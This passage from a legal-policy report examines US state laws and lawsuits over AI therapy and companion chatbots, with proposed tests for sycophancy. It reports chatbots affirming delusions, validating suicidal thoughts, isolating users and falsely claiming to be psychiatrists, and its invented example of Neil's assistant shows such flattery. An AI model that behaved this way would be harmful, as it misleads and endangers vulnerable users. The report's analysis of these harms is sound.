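None of the cases in that July survey concerned an AI therapy law, and no challenge to one appears to have become public since. States have continued to pass such laws. *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) reports that Colorado enacted a ban on AI therapy chatbots on 3 June, two months after it lost *Chiles v. Salazar*, and that most of these bans rest on states' power to license mental health professionals.

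### Whether a chatbot's words are speech, and whose

A state could avoid these free speech limits if a chatbot's replies were not speech. The leading decision on that question is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the suit over the death of Sewell Setzer III. The defendants compared chatting with a character to talking with a computer-controlled character in a video game, according to Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). Courts have long protected video games as speech, but on 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in Florida, denied the defendants' request to dismiss the suit on free speech grounds.

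Her ruling was more tentative than many headlines suggested. She wrote that she was "not prepared" to treat the output as speech "at this stage", and Tiku and Sands (2025) report that she criticised the companies for not explaining why "words strung together" by an AI system should count as speech. She also let Character Technologies assert its users' constitutional right to receive the chatbot's messages, as the Free Speech Center notes.

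No appeals court has reviewed Conway's decision, and other judges are free to disagree with it. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* explains that a defendant usually cannot appeal immediately when a federal judge refuses to dismiss a case. Google and Character.AI settled suits in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation*.

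FIRE, a free speech organisation, says the rights at stake belong to the developer who designed the chatbot and the user who writes the prompts. Nobody prominent in the debate argues that the chatbot itself has rights. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, makes the fullest case. He argues that Americans have a right to encounter ideas whatever their source, and that companies exercise editorial control when they choose training data, set goals for a model and build its guardrails. For the second point he relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court discussed social media platforms' choices about which posts to show.

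The America First Policy Institute replies that *Moody* mostly left the question open. The Court did not rule on feeds whose algorithms respond only to what users do online, giving them what they seem to want without applying any standards of the company's own. That description fits a sycophantic chatbot fairly well. Training a model to refuse racist jokes is an editorial choice, but a developer whose model tells every user that they are right has arguably expressed no view of its own, because the view came from the user.

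Most courts will probably treat most chatbot output as protected speech. If it were not speech, a state could forbid chatbots to criticise its governor, and few judges would accept that. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) calls the possible denial of protection surprising and unfortunate. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, argues that speech is not always protected and that some states already make it a crime to tell someone to commit suicide. A state should therefore assume that chatbots produce speech and write a rule that would still survive a First Amendment challenge.

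### How each kind of rule would fare

The table assumes that a court treats the chatbot's output as speech. The last column is a prediction, since no court has yet tested any of these rules against *Chiles*.

| Rule | What it depends on | The state's best defence | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No false claims to a licence | Content, but only false content | Fraud and misleading advertising have long been punishable | Survives |
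| No therapy without a licensed professional | Content and purpose | It takes no side, and software has no qualifications | Uncertain; worse for broad definitions |
| Disclosure for products with a mental health purpose | The product's apparent purpose | The notice is factual and uncontroversial | Mostly survives |
| No affirming of particular beliefs | Viewpoint | Narrow limits on encouraging suicide or violence | Fails, outside those limits |

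A ban on false licence claims is the safest because fraud is one of the few kinds of speech that the Court has always let governments punish for its content. But in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) the Court refused to let the government punish false statements merely for being false, and Gorsuch cited that refusal with approval. A state therefore has a stronger case against a company that uses such a claim to win or keep customers than against a user's private fiction about a psychiatrist.

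Two existing laws restrict more than false claims to hold a licence. California's AB 489 covers a profession's "terms, letters, or phrases", and after the Louisiana ruling the state would be wise to enforce it only against wording that implies a licence. Tennessee's ban covers claims about ability, so if a company proved such a claim in a good clinical trial, the state would be suppressing a true statement and could no longer justify doing so as fraud prevention.

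Challenges to bans on unlicensed therapy are harder to predict. Illinois would argue that its Act takes no side in any debate, because a chatbot may not treat depression by any method or from any point of view. Kagan's concurrence supports that argument. The company would answer that Illinois offers software no way to qualify for a licence, and would cite *Brokamp*, where the rule also took no side but still failed.

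Whether a law survives would then depend largely on its definition. The word "improve" in the Illinois Act makes narrow tailoring almost impossible to show. California's vetoed SB 903 would have been easier to defend because it had a narrower definition and exempted chatbots that the FDA had cleared.

Utah's disclosure rule fits the first *NIFLA* exception closely, because a notice that a chatbot is not human is factual and nobody seriously disputes it. A warning that chatbots damage mental health would be more vulnerable to challenge, because the evidence is incomplete and companies contest it. NetChoice (2026), a trade association for internet companies, makes this kind of objection in its suit against a Minnesota law requiring mental health warnings, and quotes *Chiles* on the government's power to "command our tongues". Utah's privacy rules are safer than its disclosure rule, as most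 of them govern what a company does with data.

*Chiles* could still damage Utah's scheme indirectly. If courts decide that a state cannot bring charges of unlicensed practice over conversation alone, companies would no longer need the defence they earn by filing a safety policy.

### A rule against agreeing with users

None of those three rules covers a chatbot that tells a man his family is plotting against him. A legislature could try to forbid such replies by barring chatbots from affirming delusions or other harmful beliefs. This ban would most directly address the harm that families allege, but it would also be the least likely to survive a constitutional challenge.

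The case against the new rule follows almost directly from *Chiles*. Colorado let counsellors affirm a teenager's identity but not help change it. The new rule would reverse this by letting a chatbot challenge a belief but not affirm it. Kagan considered the opposite of Colorado's law, a ban on therapy affirming a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, and wrote that the First Amendment would apply in the same way. A hostile legislature could easily create a similar ban by listing a transgender teenager's account of themselves among the beliefs that chatbots may not validate.

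Under the proposed rule, someone would also have to decide which beliefs are delusions. Gorsuch recalled that American psychiatry's diagnostic manual once classified homosexuality as a mental disorder. Had chatbots and the rule existed then, a chatbot could have broken the law by telling a gay man that nothing was wrong with him. Religious experiences raise the same problem, as do users' suspicions that the government is watching them, since these are sometimes correct.

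The state would also struggle to prove that such a rule was necessary. In 2011, when the Supreme Court struck down California's limits on selling violent video games to children, it faulted the state for relying on studies that showed correlation at best. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues dealt with everyday quarrels, and the evidence on psychosis and suicide is much weaker. A company would point to less restrictive remedies, such as damages after a proved injury.

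The state has a serious argument that some false beliefs are not part of any public debate. In the test by Moore and colleagues, a user claimed to be dead, and a government that wanted chatbots to disagree would hardly be imposing an orthodoxy. The state can also argue that the First Amendment relies on other people being able to answer a bad idea, and nobody else sees the chatbot's reply. This second argument is attractive, but it did not help Colorado, whose law also governed private conversations between two people.

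Listeners' rights may give the state a better argument. If a chatbot's output is protected because users have a right to receive information, the state can argue that flattery frustrates that right. Many people in the experiments thought the agreeable chatbot was objective and did not know that it was giving their own opinions back to them. A rule that helps users get what they asked for differs from one that keeps ideas from them, but judges will be wary of letting the government decide which answers are honest.

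A more promising rule could, without mentioning any belief, require companies to test whether their models change an answer merely because the user seems to want a different one, and to reduce the effect. A model can fail that test by telling a conservative that he is right and then telling a progressive that she is right to believe the opposite. The state would not need to decide which of them was correct. Because such a rule would not favour any opinion, it fits Kagan's description of laws that pose little danger of censorship.

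Companies can reply with an argument from Jackson's dissent, that rules which look neutral become viewpoint-based when somebody applies them. To decide that a model agreed "too much" with a woman about her sister, for example, a regulator has to form an opinion about the sister. This argument is strong against a rule that punishes individual conversations. It is much weaker against a rule that only compares a model's answers to the same question when the user's stated opinion varies, because the regulator doesn't have to decide which answer is correct.

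Even the neutral version could fail. Kagan and Sotomayor are two votes for it, and Jackson is probably a third, but the majority repeated that content-based laws generally face strict scrutiny. A state would need at least two more justices, or would have to persuade the Court that a rule about how a company tests its product does not regulate speech.

A state needs a less delicate argument to forbid encouraging suicide. Some states already punish people for it, as Franks's example shows, and a rule that only barred chatbots from urging a user to die or supplying a method would be about as narrow as a speech rule can be. It would have applied to some of the worst messages in the logs that Moore and colleagues studied. The far more common replies, which endorsed users' beliefs that they had made a grand discovery or were being persecuted, would remain lawful.

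## Rules on how a chatbot behaves, whatever it is called

Some states now regulate how a chatbot behaves in personal conversations, whether or not it provides therapy. For example, their laws require companies to detect when a user talks about suicide. New York and California passed the first of these laws in 2025. Many states copied them in 2026, and newer laws in Washington, Oregon and California also restrict flattery or other ways of keeping users attached. These newer restrictions are the closest any state has come to directly regulating a chatbot's tendency to agree with users, but they protect only children.

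### The first two laws

New York's law on "AI companions" took effect on 5 November 2025. It bars anyone from operating one without a protocol that makes reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refers the user to a service such as the 988 crisis line (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701*). The company must also tell users that they are not talking to a human. It must do so at the start of an interaction, though it need not give this opening notice more than once a day, and at least every three hours if the interaction continues (Counsel Stack, *N.Y. General Business § 1702*, 2026).

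*U.S. states are all over the map* (Lopopolo, 2026) reports that the state attorney general can fine a company up to $15,000 a day, and that the money goes to a suicide prevention fund. If that limit applies per company rather than per user, a full year of violations would cost about $5.5 million. That could close a small companion app but would have little effect on a large AI company.

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) has applied since January 2026. It requires a company to maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide or self-harm, which includes referring suicidal users to a crisis service. From July 2027, the company must also report each year how many referrals it made. If it knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is AI, suggest a break at least every three hours, and take reasonable measures against sexual material.

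SB 243 differs most from New York's law in who can enforce it. Under SB 243, anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. Users therefore do not have to wait for an attorney general to act, but they must prove that the violation injured them.

Both laws leave it unclear whether a protocol has to work every time. If a chatbot misses one user's plea for help, the company can argue that it maintained a reasonable protocol that failed once. The user's lawyer would reply that the law requires a referral whenever someone expresses suicidal thoughts. New York's phrase "reasonable efforts" favours the company, while California's wording is more open to either reading.

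As introduced, California's SB 243 would have required companies to avoid addictive tricks and unpredictable rewards, according to StateScoop. The enacted law has no such requirement, although a late summary of the bill, the California Legislature's *SB 243 (Padilla and Becker)* (2025), still described its aim as addressing "emotional manipulation risks". Many advocacy groups withdrew their support after legislators made changes that the industry had requested, according to *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study by JCOTS, the Virginia legislature's technology commission.

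The remaining rules are useful in a crisis but do little about chatbots' tendency to agree with users. Someone who talks to a chatbot for an hour each night would see New York's opening notice but never reach the three-hour reminder. The notices may also do little for users who see them, since Cheng and colleagues found that labelling advice as AI-generated did not weaken its influence.

### Which chatbots count as companions

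These laws avoid defining therapy, but they still have to define a companion. Under New York State Senate's *Section 1700* (2025), a product counts as one only if it remembers earlier sessions to personalise the interaction, asks emotional questions that the user did not prompt, and keeps up a dialogue about personal matters. The law excludes systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance.

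ChatGPT can remember past conversations and will discuss a divorce for weeks. OpenAI could still argue that ChatGPT mostly answers questions and seldom raises emotional subjects itself, or that the company designed it mainly for work and research. Either argument might succeed, and New York's duties would then not apply to the chatbot with the most American users.

California's definition is broader, covering any chatbot that can meet social needs and sustain a relationship. It exempts productivity tools only if they are used for nothing else. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) treats ChatGPT and Google's Gemini as possible companion chatbots, noting that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has promoted ChatGPT's ability to "act like a friend". That is probably the better reading of the definition, but Future of Privacy Forum's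 *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warns that makers of general-purpose products may remain uncertain. The committee's staff also noted that a cable industry group opposing another California bill called the state's definition too broad and recommended New York's. This suggests that the industry expects New York's law to cover fewer products.

JCOTS concluded that legislators should drop the distinction, because the risks come from the underlying models and their design, however a company markets the product. The logs of delusional spirals support this, since most of the people in them were talking to GPT-4o, which OpenAI offered for any task.

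### The clauses on flattery and dependence

Legislators in 34 states introduced about 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and JCOTS counted 16 that had become law by the end of July. Most require some mix of notices, crisis protocols and protections for minors. *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) marks only Washington's HB 2225 as covering sycophancy among the laws enacted by late August.

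According to Gluck's *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (2026), Washington requires companies, from January 2027, to take reasonable measures to stop companion chatbots from using "manipulative engagement techniques" on minors. These include "excessive praise designed to foster emotional attachment or prolong use" and outputs designed to isolate a child from family or friends. A chatbot also may not encourage a child to keep things from parents, or act lonely when the child tries to leave.

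Oregon's SB 1546 takes effect on the same day. For minors, it restricts "variable rewards or affirmations to reinforce behavior or maximize engagement", which resembles the clause that California removed from SB 243. It also bars a chatbot from telling a minor that it is sentient or simulating emotional dependence on the minor.

California's SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, goes further than either. Newsom signed it in September after Adam Raine's mother testified for it. From July 2027, under the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), companies must take reasonable measures to stop companion chatbots from doing a long list of things with users under 18, including giving "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context", encouraging the child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support, and claiming a special understanding of the child.

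| Law | In force | Words on flattery | Who those words protect | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law | November 2025 | None | Nobody | Attorney general, up to $15,000 a day |
| California, SB 243 | January 2026 | None | Nobody | Injured users, at least $1,000 per violation |
| Washington, HB 2225 | January 2027 | "excessive praise designed to foster emotional attachment or prolong use" | Known minors, and users of products directed at minors | State consumer protection law, including suits by injured users |
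| Oregon, SB 1546 | January 2027 | "variable rewards or affirmations" | Users whom the company has reason to believe are minors | Injured users, at least $1,000 per violation |
| California, SB 1119 | July 2027 | "excessive praise or flattery" | Users under 18 | Prosecutors, up to $15,000 per child; children who suffer actual harm |

A chatbot can also cause problems without praising the user. If a fifteen-year-old writes that her friends secretly hate her, for example, the chatbot might agree and advise her to stop trusting them. California's flattery clause would not cover that reply, but Washington's clause on isolation might, if the state could show that the company designed the chatbot to produce such replies.

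An earlier version of SB 1119 would have come closer. In April, the Office of Assemblymember Buffy Wicks (2026) listed sycophancy among the things that SB 1119 and its twin bill would prevent. By July the bill barred "excessively sycophantic" responses to children. It defined sycophancy as validating what users want "for the primary purpose or effect of optimizing engagement", and treated it as excessive when it was likely to impair their autonomy or choices. The enacted text uses neither term. Legislators also dropped a general duty not to pose an "unreasonable risk" of harm to minors, found in earlier versions published by CalMatters (2026). "Flattery" is easier for a company to understand, but the abandoned definition described the worst cases much better.

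The most enforceable parts of SB 1119 restrict time and memory rather than flattery. Unless a parent changes the settings, a child can talk to a company's companion chatbots for only one hour at a time and two hours a day, and the chatbot may not carry memories from one conversation into the next. Anyone with the logs can check these limits without judging the replies. The limits also address a known weakness, because models were worse at discouraging self-harm after 350 earlier messages than without them. But they will also cut off a lonely teenager who would sensibly use a chatbot for three hours on a bad day.

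None of the three flattery clauses protects adults. Eugene Torres, the accountant who came to believe he lived in a false universe, would have had no claim under them. The California committee describes a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT called a 23-year-old Texan a "king" and a "hero" on the night he killed himself. He would have had no claim under the clauses either. California's law lets a company skip age checks if it gives every user the children's protections, but few companies are likely to do this because adults would then face the two-hour limit too.

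The laws do more for adults in a crisis. For users of any age, Washington requires reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from encouraging self-harm or describing how to do it. Oregon requires more help for a user who remains suicidal after a referral.

SB 1119 also deletes SB 243's break reminders and other duties towards known minors, but the replacements do not apply until July 2027. If the deletion takes effect in January, as California laws usually do, children will have fewer protections under state law for six months.

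### Tennessee's stricter approach

Legilist's *SB 1700* (2026) summarises a Tennessee law, enacted in May, that bans companies from offering minors a companion chatbot capable of encouraging self-harm, violence or disordered eating, among other things. The California Legislature passed a similar ban, *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), but Governor Newsom vetoed it.

A capability test makes proof simple, since one bad transcript shows that the chatbot is capable of the behaviour. But a determined user can eventually get almost any language model to misbehave. Read strictly, Tennessee's law would therefore keep minors from using any companion chatbot, even one that almost always behaves well.

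Another Tennessee bill shows how far a legislature could take this idea. As introduced, it would have made it a Class A felony to train AI to "provide emotional support", according to PPC Land's *Tennessee senator introduces bill that could make AI companion training a felony*. The ban would have covered the most valuable thing chatbots do for distressed people as well as the most dangerous. Legislators turned the bill into a study (State of Tennessee, 2026).

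### The attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission

The December 2025 letter from 42 attorneys general dealt with chatbots' tendency to agree with users more directly than any statute. It went to 13 AI companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and Character Technologies. The California committee quotes the letter's central claim, that "sycophantic and delusional outputs are dark patterns". A dark pattern is a design that manipulates people into choices they would not otherwise make, and regulators already treat many dark patterns as unfair or deceptive. The letter therefore implies that states could act against sycophancy without any new law.

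The attorneys general wanted the companies to adopt policies on sycophantic and delusional outputs, and to train the people who rate a model's answers to follow those policies. That is a sensible place to start, because those ratings are one source of the problem. The attorneys general also demanded safety tests before release, and a recall of any product whose dangerous outputs a company could not stop. A recall is practical for chatbots, as OpenAI showed when it withdrew an update that made GPT-4o flatter users.

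The letter has no legal force, and the companies do not seem to have published direct replies. The committee lists steps that companies took in response to lawsuits and public concern, mostly before the letter. Character.AI barred users under 18, OpenAI and Meta offered parental controls, and xAI added a mode for children. Nearly all of these measures control who may use a chatbot, which subjects it will discuss or what parents can see. They may well prevent some deaths, but they leave the chatbot as agreeable as before with everyone else.

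Lawyers nonetheless took the letter seriously. One told Bloomberg Government that it was a "seminal" moment because it showed that more than 40 states expected companies to fix the problem. The letter could also matter in a later case, because a company that received it will struggle to claim it had never heard of the danger.

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, Alphabet, Character Technologies, Meta, Instagram, OpenAI, Snap and xAI, to explain how they test companion chatbots for safety and limit harm to children. The orders do not accuse the companies of anything. JCOTS mentioned no results in its August 2026 review of the inquiry, and none appear to have become public since. The answers could be very useful because only the companies know how often their models agree with users in trouble.

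### What an injured user has to prove

Injury suits already cover adults and don't require a finding that the chatbot practised therapy. The injured person or their family generally has to prove that the company designed the product badly or acted carelessly, and that this caused the injury. In *Garcia*, the suit over Sewell Setzer III's death, Judge Conway let product liability claims proceed where they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas expressed in it. Under that distinction, it is easier to sue over engagement features than over a particular sentence the chatbot wrote, and sycophancy falls somewhere between the two.

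Character.AI and Google settled the wrongful-death suits against them in January 2026, before a verdict, without disclosing the terms or admitting liability, according to the blogger stephenvantran (2026). One of those suits concerned Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado. The families presumably received money, but the settlements set no precedent for later plaintiffs on whether a chatbot's design can cause a suicide.

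The suit over Adam Raine's death, still pending as of July 2026, could provide one. The family alleges that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts over several months, discouraged him from seeking his family's help and gave him advice on methods. The last two allegations are much easier to present as a defect than the first, because a jury can decide that a product should not help a 16-year-old plan his death without relying on a theory of sycophancy.

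A Texas case shows how hard it is to judge ordinary validation. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a suit by the parents of an autistic boy, J.F., who became violent towards them. He had complained about them to a Character.AI character that posed as a psychologist, and it replied, "It's like your entire childhood has been robbed from you". A therapist could conceivably say something similar to a child who was actually being abused, but the character had only the boy's account, and his parents say the reply helped turn him against them.

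Causation is the hardest element to prove. A company will point to illness, family trouble or drugs that came before the chatbot. In the Vanderbilt study, chatbots seldom seemed to have started the illness, so most people in that position would have to prove that the chatbot made an existing illness worse. Suicide cases have the advantage of a written record. SB 1119 will help there by making companies preserve, for at least three years, certain conversations that show a child's risk of serious self-harm.

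### The states' suits against OpenAI

In June 2026 Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and Altman for unfair and deceptive practices, alleging that they promoted ChatGPT in a way that led average consumers to believe it had clinical expertise and accuracy. Florida has to prove that the promotion was misleading, but it does not have to prove what caused a particular death. OpenAI can answer that it never sold ChatGPT as a clinician, so the case may depend on how much a company can legally imply about its product's medical ability without stating it.

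Eight more attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October (Tech Policy Press, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to their complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry. No court appears to have decided any of these cases by early December.

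The October suits treat the chatbot's agreement with users as evidence that a safety claim was false. A judge has to decide only whether OpenAI's statements gave the public an accurate picture of the chatbot, not how agreeable chatbots should be. This is probably the states' best legal way to address sycophancy at present. Its obvious weakness is that a company that promises less about safety is harder to sue.

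Kentucky's January 2026 suit against Character Technologies depends less on promises. It alleges that the company used deceptive and addictive design to hook minors. Many consumer protection laws also forbid practices that are unfair without being deceptive, usually because they cause serious injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid. A user who doesn't know that a chatbot is flattering him cannot easily avoid the flattery. But a state relying on unfairness would have to prove the injury, and the evidence on psychosis and suicide has gaps.

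### What a log can prove

A missed crisis referral is fairly easy to prove. If a user wrote that she wanted to die, an investigator can check the chat log to see whether the chatbot replied with a hotline number. Investigators can also send a similar message from an ordinary account and check the reply, and a family often has the original messages on a phone.

The yearly counts that California and Oregon require are less informative. A company may report 50,000 referrals because it has many distressed users or because its detector flags too many messages, while a count of 500 may mean that it has few distressed users or that its detector misses most of them. The useful figure would be the share of suicidal messages that received a referral, which neither law requires companies to report.

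A referral also doesn't prove that the rest of the conversation was safe. A chatbot can give the hotline number and then go back to agreeing that nobody would miss the user. Oregon's requirement of further help addresses this better than the other laws, though Gluck points out that the statute does not define that help.

Excessive agreement is much harder to prove. No statute sets a numerical threshold for it, and most of these states have no agency that could write detailed rules. Gluck also notes that Washington's ban on discouraging breaks could cover many ordinary exchanges. Mondaq's *Washington's New AI Companion Chatbot Law* advises that a company's risk grows as its chatbot comes closer to a listed technique, especially over long use. That advice is fair, but it doesn't give engineers a standard they can measure against.

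### How a regulator could measure agreement

Researchers have already built most of what a regulator would need. A regulator could repeat Cheng and colleagues' Reddit test on every major chatbot, using 1,000 new disputes in which voters had blamed the writer. With a sample that size, chance would rarely move a score near 50% by more than about three points, so large differences between companies would be real.

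The test also needs disputes in which the voters thought the writer was right. Otherwise, a chatbot that scolded everybody would get a perfect score. A regulator should penalise chatbots for blaming writers who are right as well as for siding with writers who are wrong, because a chatbot that blames a woman for her husband's violence is dangerous too.

Another test does not rely on voters. The regulator describes each dispute to the chatbot twice, in separate conversations, once from each person's side. If the chatbot sides with the storyteller 90% of the time in each version, it must have supported both opponents in at least 80% of the disputes. Some of this is reasonable, since each person leaves out different facts, so the regulator would give the same pairs to human readers and compare the results.

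Both tests use short exchanges, but the worst harm builds up over long ones. The long conversations in *DelusionEval* would help to test for it. A regulator would have to test the product that the public uses, with its memory and standing instructions, because the model alone may behave differently. It would also need to keep some of the test material secret and replace it often, or companies would train their models to pass.

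Someone still has to choose a passing score. One modest rule would bar a company from releasing a version that scores clearly worse than the last. This rule might have stopped the GPT-4o update that OpenAI had to withdraw, but it would let a company that started with a very sycophantic model keep it. Another option is to publish every company's score and let users choose, although people in the experiments preferred the agreeable chatbot. JCOTS suggests a compromise in which companies offer a default model with limited sycophancy and adults can choose a different one.

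California has some of the rules needed for this. Under SB 1119, a company that admits children must assess the risks before releasing a new or substantially modified companion chatbot. It must cite the public benchmarks it consulted, and explain why if it used no others. But the company chooses the tests, and the law sets no passing score. Companies have until January 2029 to complete a first independent audit of an existing chatbot, and those with under $500 million in yearly revenue are exempt until 2032. That probably exempts most companion apps, including a platform that sold at auction for about $32 million.

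### Who decides what deserves agreement

The main objection to any such rule is that the state would end up judging people's beliefs. SB 1119 already requires some judgement of this kind. If a chatbot tells a 14-year-old that her poem is brilliant, a court must judge the poem to decide whether the praise was "disproportionate to the context". A lawsuit over one poem is unlikely, but the same clause covers a chatbot's response to a boy who describes his religious visions or his plan to leave school.

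Washington's wording reduces the problem because it depends on what the praise was designed to do. A prosecutor could use internal documents to show that a company trained its chatbot to praise children to keep them online, without having to assess the poem. But the wording may not cover a company that makes its chatbot flattering unintentionally, by training it on users' ratings. California's abandoned definition did, because it included the "effect" of optimising engagement as well as the purpose.

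The two-sided test almost completely avoids judging beliefs, and a regulator could extend it to delusions. One tester writes as a man who is sure his neighbours are following him. Another writes as his sister, describes the same events and says she is worried about him. If the chatbot tells the man he is probably right and tells his sister he needs a doctor, it has given each of them the answer they wanted. The regulator can record that as a failure without deciding whether anyone was following him. This seems a much safer basis for a rule than a list of beliefs that chatbots may not affirm, and it fits the kind of neutral rule that might survive *Chiles*.

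The test would still pass a chatbot that told both the man and his sister that the neighbours were following him, because its answers were consistent. It would also pass one that answered both of them vaguely. If the man then attacked a neighbour, a court would have to decide whether the chatbot's replies had helped cause the attack, and the test result would be of little use to either side.

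## Three conversations tested against every rule

The rules are easier to compare when they are all applied to the same facts. Neil, Carla and Joan are invented, but real people have had conversations much like theirs.

Neil uses a general-purpose assistant for work. One night he asks it why his partner, Helen, might have changed the password on her phone, and he returns to the subject every night for three weeks. "She told our doctor I'm not sleeping," he writes near the end. "She's building a case against me." The assistant replies, "That fits everything you've told me. I'd be careful what you say to her." He asks whether he is imagining it. "No," it answers. "You're seeing a pattern other people would miss." Helen called the doctor because she was frightened for him, and she isn't plotting anything. Neil moves into a motel and stops answering his brother's calls. Neither he nor the assistant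 ever mentions therapy, illness or suicide.

Carla opens a role-play app and picks Dr Vance, a character that another user wrote. "I've been tired and flat for a month," she types. "I'm a psychiatrist, so I can assess you now if you like," it replies. "How are you sleeping?" It tells her to keep regular hours, get outside in the mornings and see her own doctor if she feels no better in two weeks, which is what a sensible friend would have told her. CalMatters' *As AI ‘therapists’ dish out advice* (2026) describes a real character called "Psychologist" that similarly presents itself as an expert in "empathy" and "active listening" and answers anxious messages with reassurance.

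Joan pays for a wellness app described on its store page as "not therapy". The app prompts her to write down her worries. She types, "My boss hasn't answered my email, so he's going to fire me." The app replies, "What else could explain the silence? What happened the last time he was slow?" After six weeks of this, Joan sleeps better and worries less.

Joan's exercises come from cognitive behavioural therapy, and her improvement is plausible. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites a two-week study of 70 college students in which those who used Woebot, a chatbot with scripted replies, ended up significantly less depressed and anxious. It also reports that, in preliminary studies, such chatbots had roughly half the benefit of conventional cognitive behavioural therapy.

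A good rule would change how Neil's assistant behaves, take away Dr Vance's title and leave Joan's app on sale. A real enforcer would find Neil's case harder, because they could not assume that Helen was innocent.

### What the current rules would do

This table shows whether each kind of rule applies, assuming that all three people live in a state that has it.

| Kind of rule | Neil's assistant | Carla's Dr Vance | Joan's app |
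|---|---|---|---|
| No false professional claims | No | Yes | No |
| No therapy without a licensed professional | Probably not | Probably | Doubtful |
| Duties that depend on the product's purpose | Probably not | Doubtful | Probably, but it may operate |
| A licence for personal advice | Doubtful | Probably | Probably |
| Duties on behaviour | Doubtful, and little help to him | Notices and a crisis protocol | Notices and a crisis protocol |

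Whether a rule applies is only part of the question, because somebody also has to enforce it and defend it in court.

| Kind of rule | What the enforcer must prove | Who brings the case | When | Free speech risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No false professional claims | The chatbot or its maker used a barred title or claim | Licensing board or attorney general; in Tennessee, individuals too | Before harm | Low |
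| No therapy without a licensed professional | The service was therapy and no licensed person conducted it | State department | Before harm | High if the definition is broad |
| Duties that depend on the product's purpose | What the maker intended, or what a reasonable person would expect | Utah's consumer protection division; the FDA | Before harm | Low for notices |
| A licence for personal advice | The adviser served an individual client | Licensing board | Before harm, usually after a complaint | High since *Chiles* |
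| Duties on behaviour | A missing notice or protocol, or a design that keeps a child attached | Attorneys general, prosecutors, injured users | Before harm for protocols, after it for private suits | Low for crisis protocols, higher for flattery |

Claims rules handle Carla and Joan correctly. An investigator can ask Dr Vance the same question Carla did and save the answer. Joan's app does more than it claims to, so the rules don't restrict it. But Neil's assistant never claimed to be anyone, so a state could sue its maker for deception only if the company had promised something untrue, such as that the product was safe for people in distress.

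A therapy ban can restrict a helpful service more than a harmful one. The Illinois Act covers services to "improve" mental health, so Joan's app, which improves hers, is closer to breaking the law than Neil's assistant, which damages his. The app's maker would have to rely on the unclear exemption for self-help materials. California's SB 903 also covered services to "improve" mental health when the Senate Committee on Business, Professions and Economic Development analysed it, but legislators had removed the word by June.

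Joan's app could also cross the line without anyone at the company changing it. Madad, who built the InvisibleBench test partly around the Illinois Act, reports that models in long conversations typically start with general remarks about stress, drift into diagnostic language around the tenth turn and suggest particular drugs to raise with a doctor by about the fifteenth. An app that behaved this way might comply with the Act in a short session and break it in a long one.

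Madad also gives "you should try therapy" as an example of the treatment planning that Illinois forbids. This reading seems too strict, because telling someone to see a therapist is not treating them. A cautious company might adopt it anyway and train its assistant to withhold the advice Neil most needed.

It is unclear whether Utah's purpose rule covers Dr Vance, because a court could look at either the character or the whole app. Someone offered a psychiatric assessment might reasonably expect help with depression, while someone browsing an app full of pirates and film stars would expect entertainment. Even if the law applied, its compulsory duties concern notices, advertising and privacy, so Dr Vance could keep the title unless another law forbade it. The rule works much better for Joan. The "not therapy" label on her app probably would not exempt it under the reasonable-person test, and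 coverage would give her privacy protections without taking the app away.

A licence requirement for personal advice might cover Neil's assistant. Three weeks of nightly talk about one relationship is very personal, but nobody at the company undertook to look after him. The requirement would probably also apply in Carla's and Joan's cases, and since no state lets software qualify for a licence, it would ban all three products.

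The rules on behaviour come closest to addressing Neil's problem, but they don't cover it. The clauses on flattery don't protect him because he is an adult, and the crisis protocol doesn't apply because he never mentions suicide. In New York, Joan's app is more likely than Neil's assistant to count as a companion, since it remembers her earlier sessions and asks about her worries unprompted. That status would change very little for her, because the app would only have to remind her that it is software and be ready to refer her to a crisis line.

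Neil's only remaining option is an injury suit, which he could bring only after he had been harmed. He would have to prove that the assistant had made him worse, while its maker blamed his lack of sleep and any earlier illness. The Illinois and Nevada acts would not help him because neither gives individuals a right to sue, according to Moen (2026), in *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots*, a survey published by an app company.

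None of the three is likely to complain to a regulator. Neil thinks the assistant is his only ally, Carla got reasonable advice and Joan is pleased. Helen would complain if she could see the messages, but they are on Neil's phone. Licensed or formerly licensed professionals reported Heather Del Castillo and John Rosemond. If complaints about chatbots follow the same pattern, a therapist will report Joan's app, because anyone can see what it sells.

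The app's maker would also be an attractive plaintiff. It could show a court a satisfied customer, a recognised method and an honest label, while the state struggled to name anyone the app had hurt. A state that brought its first case against a product like this could lose on free speech grounds, and the ruling might weaken its case against more dangerous products.

### Licensed humans, under new law or old

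Supporters of SB 903 want only licensed people to provide therapy. Senator Steve Padilla accepted that professionals could use AI as a tool but said that "it cannot be the professional itself", according to his office. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences adopted a "support if amended" position.

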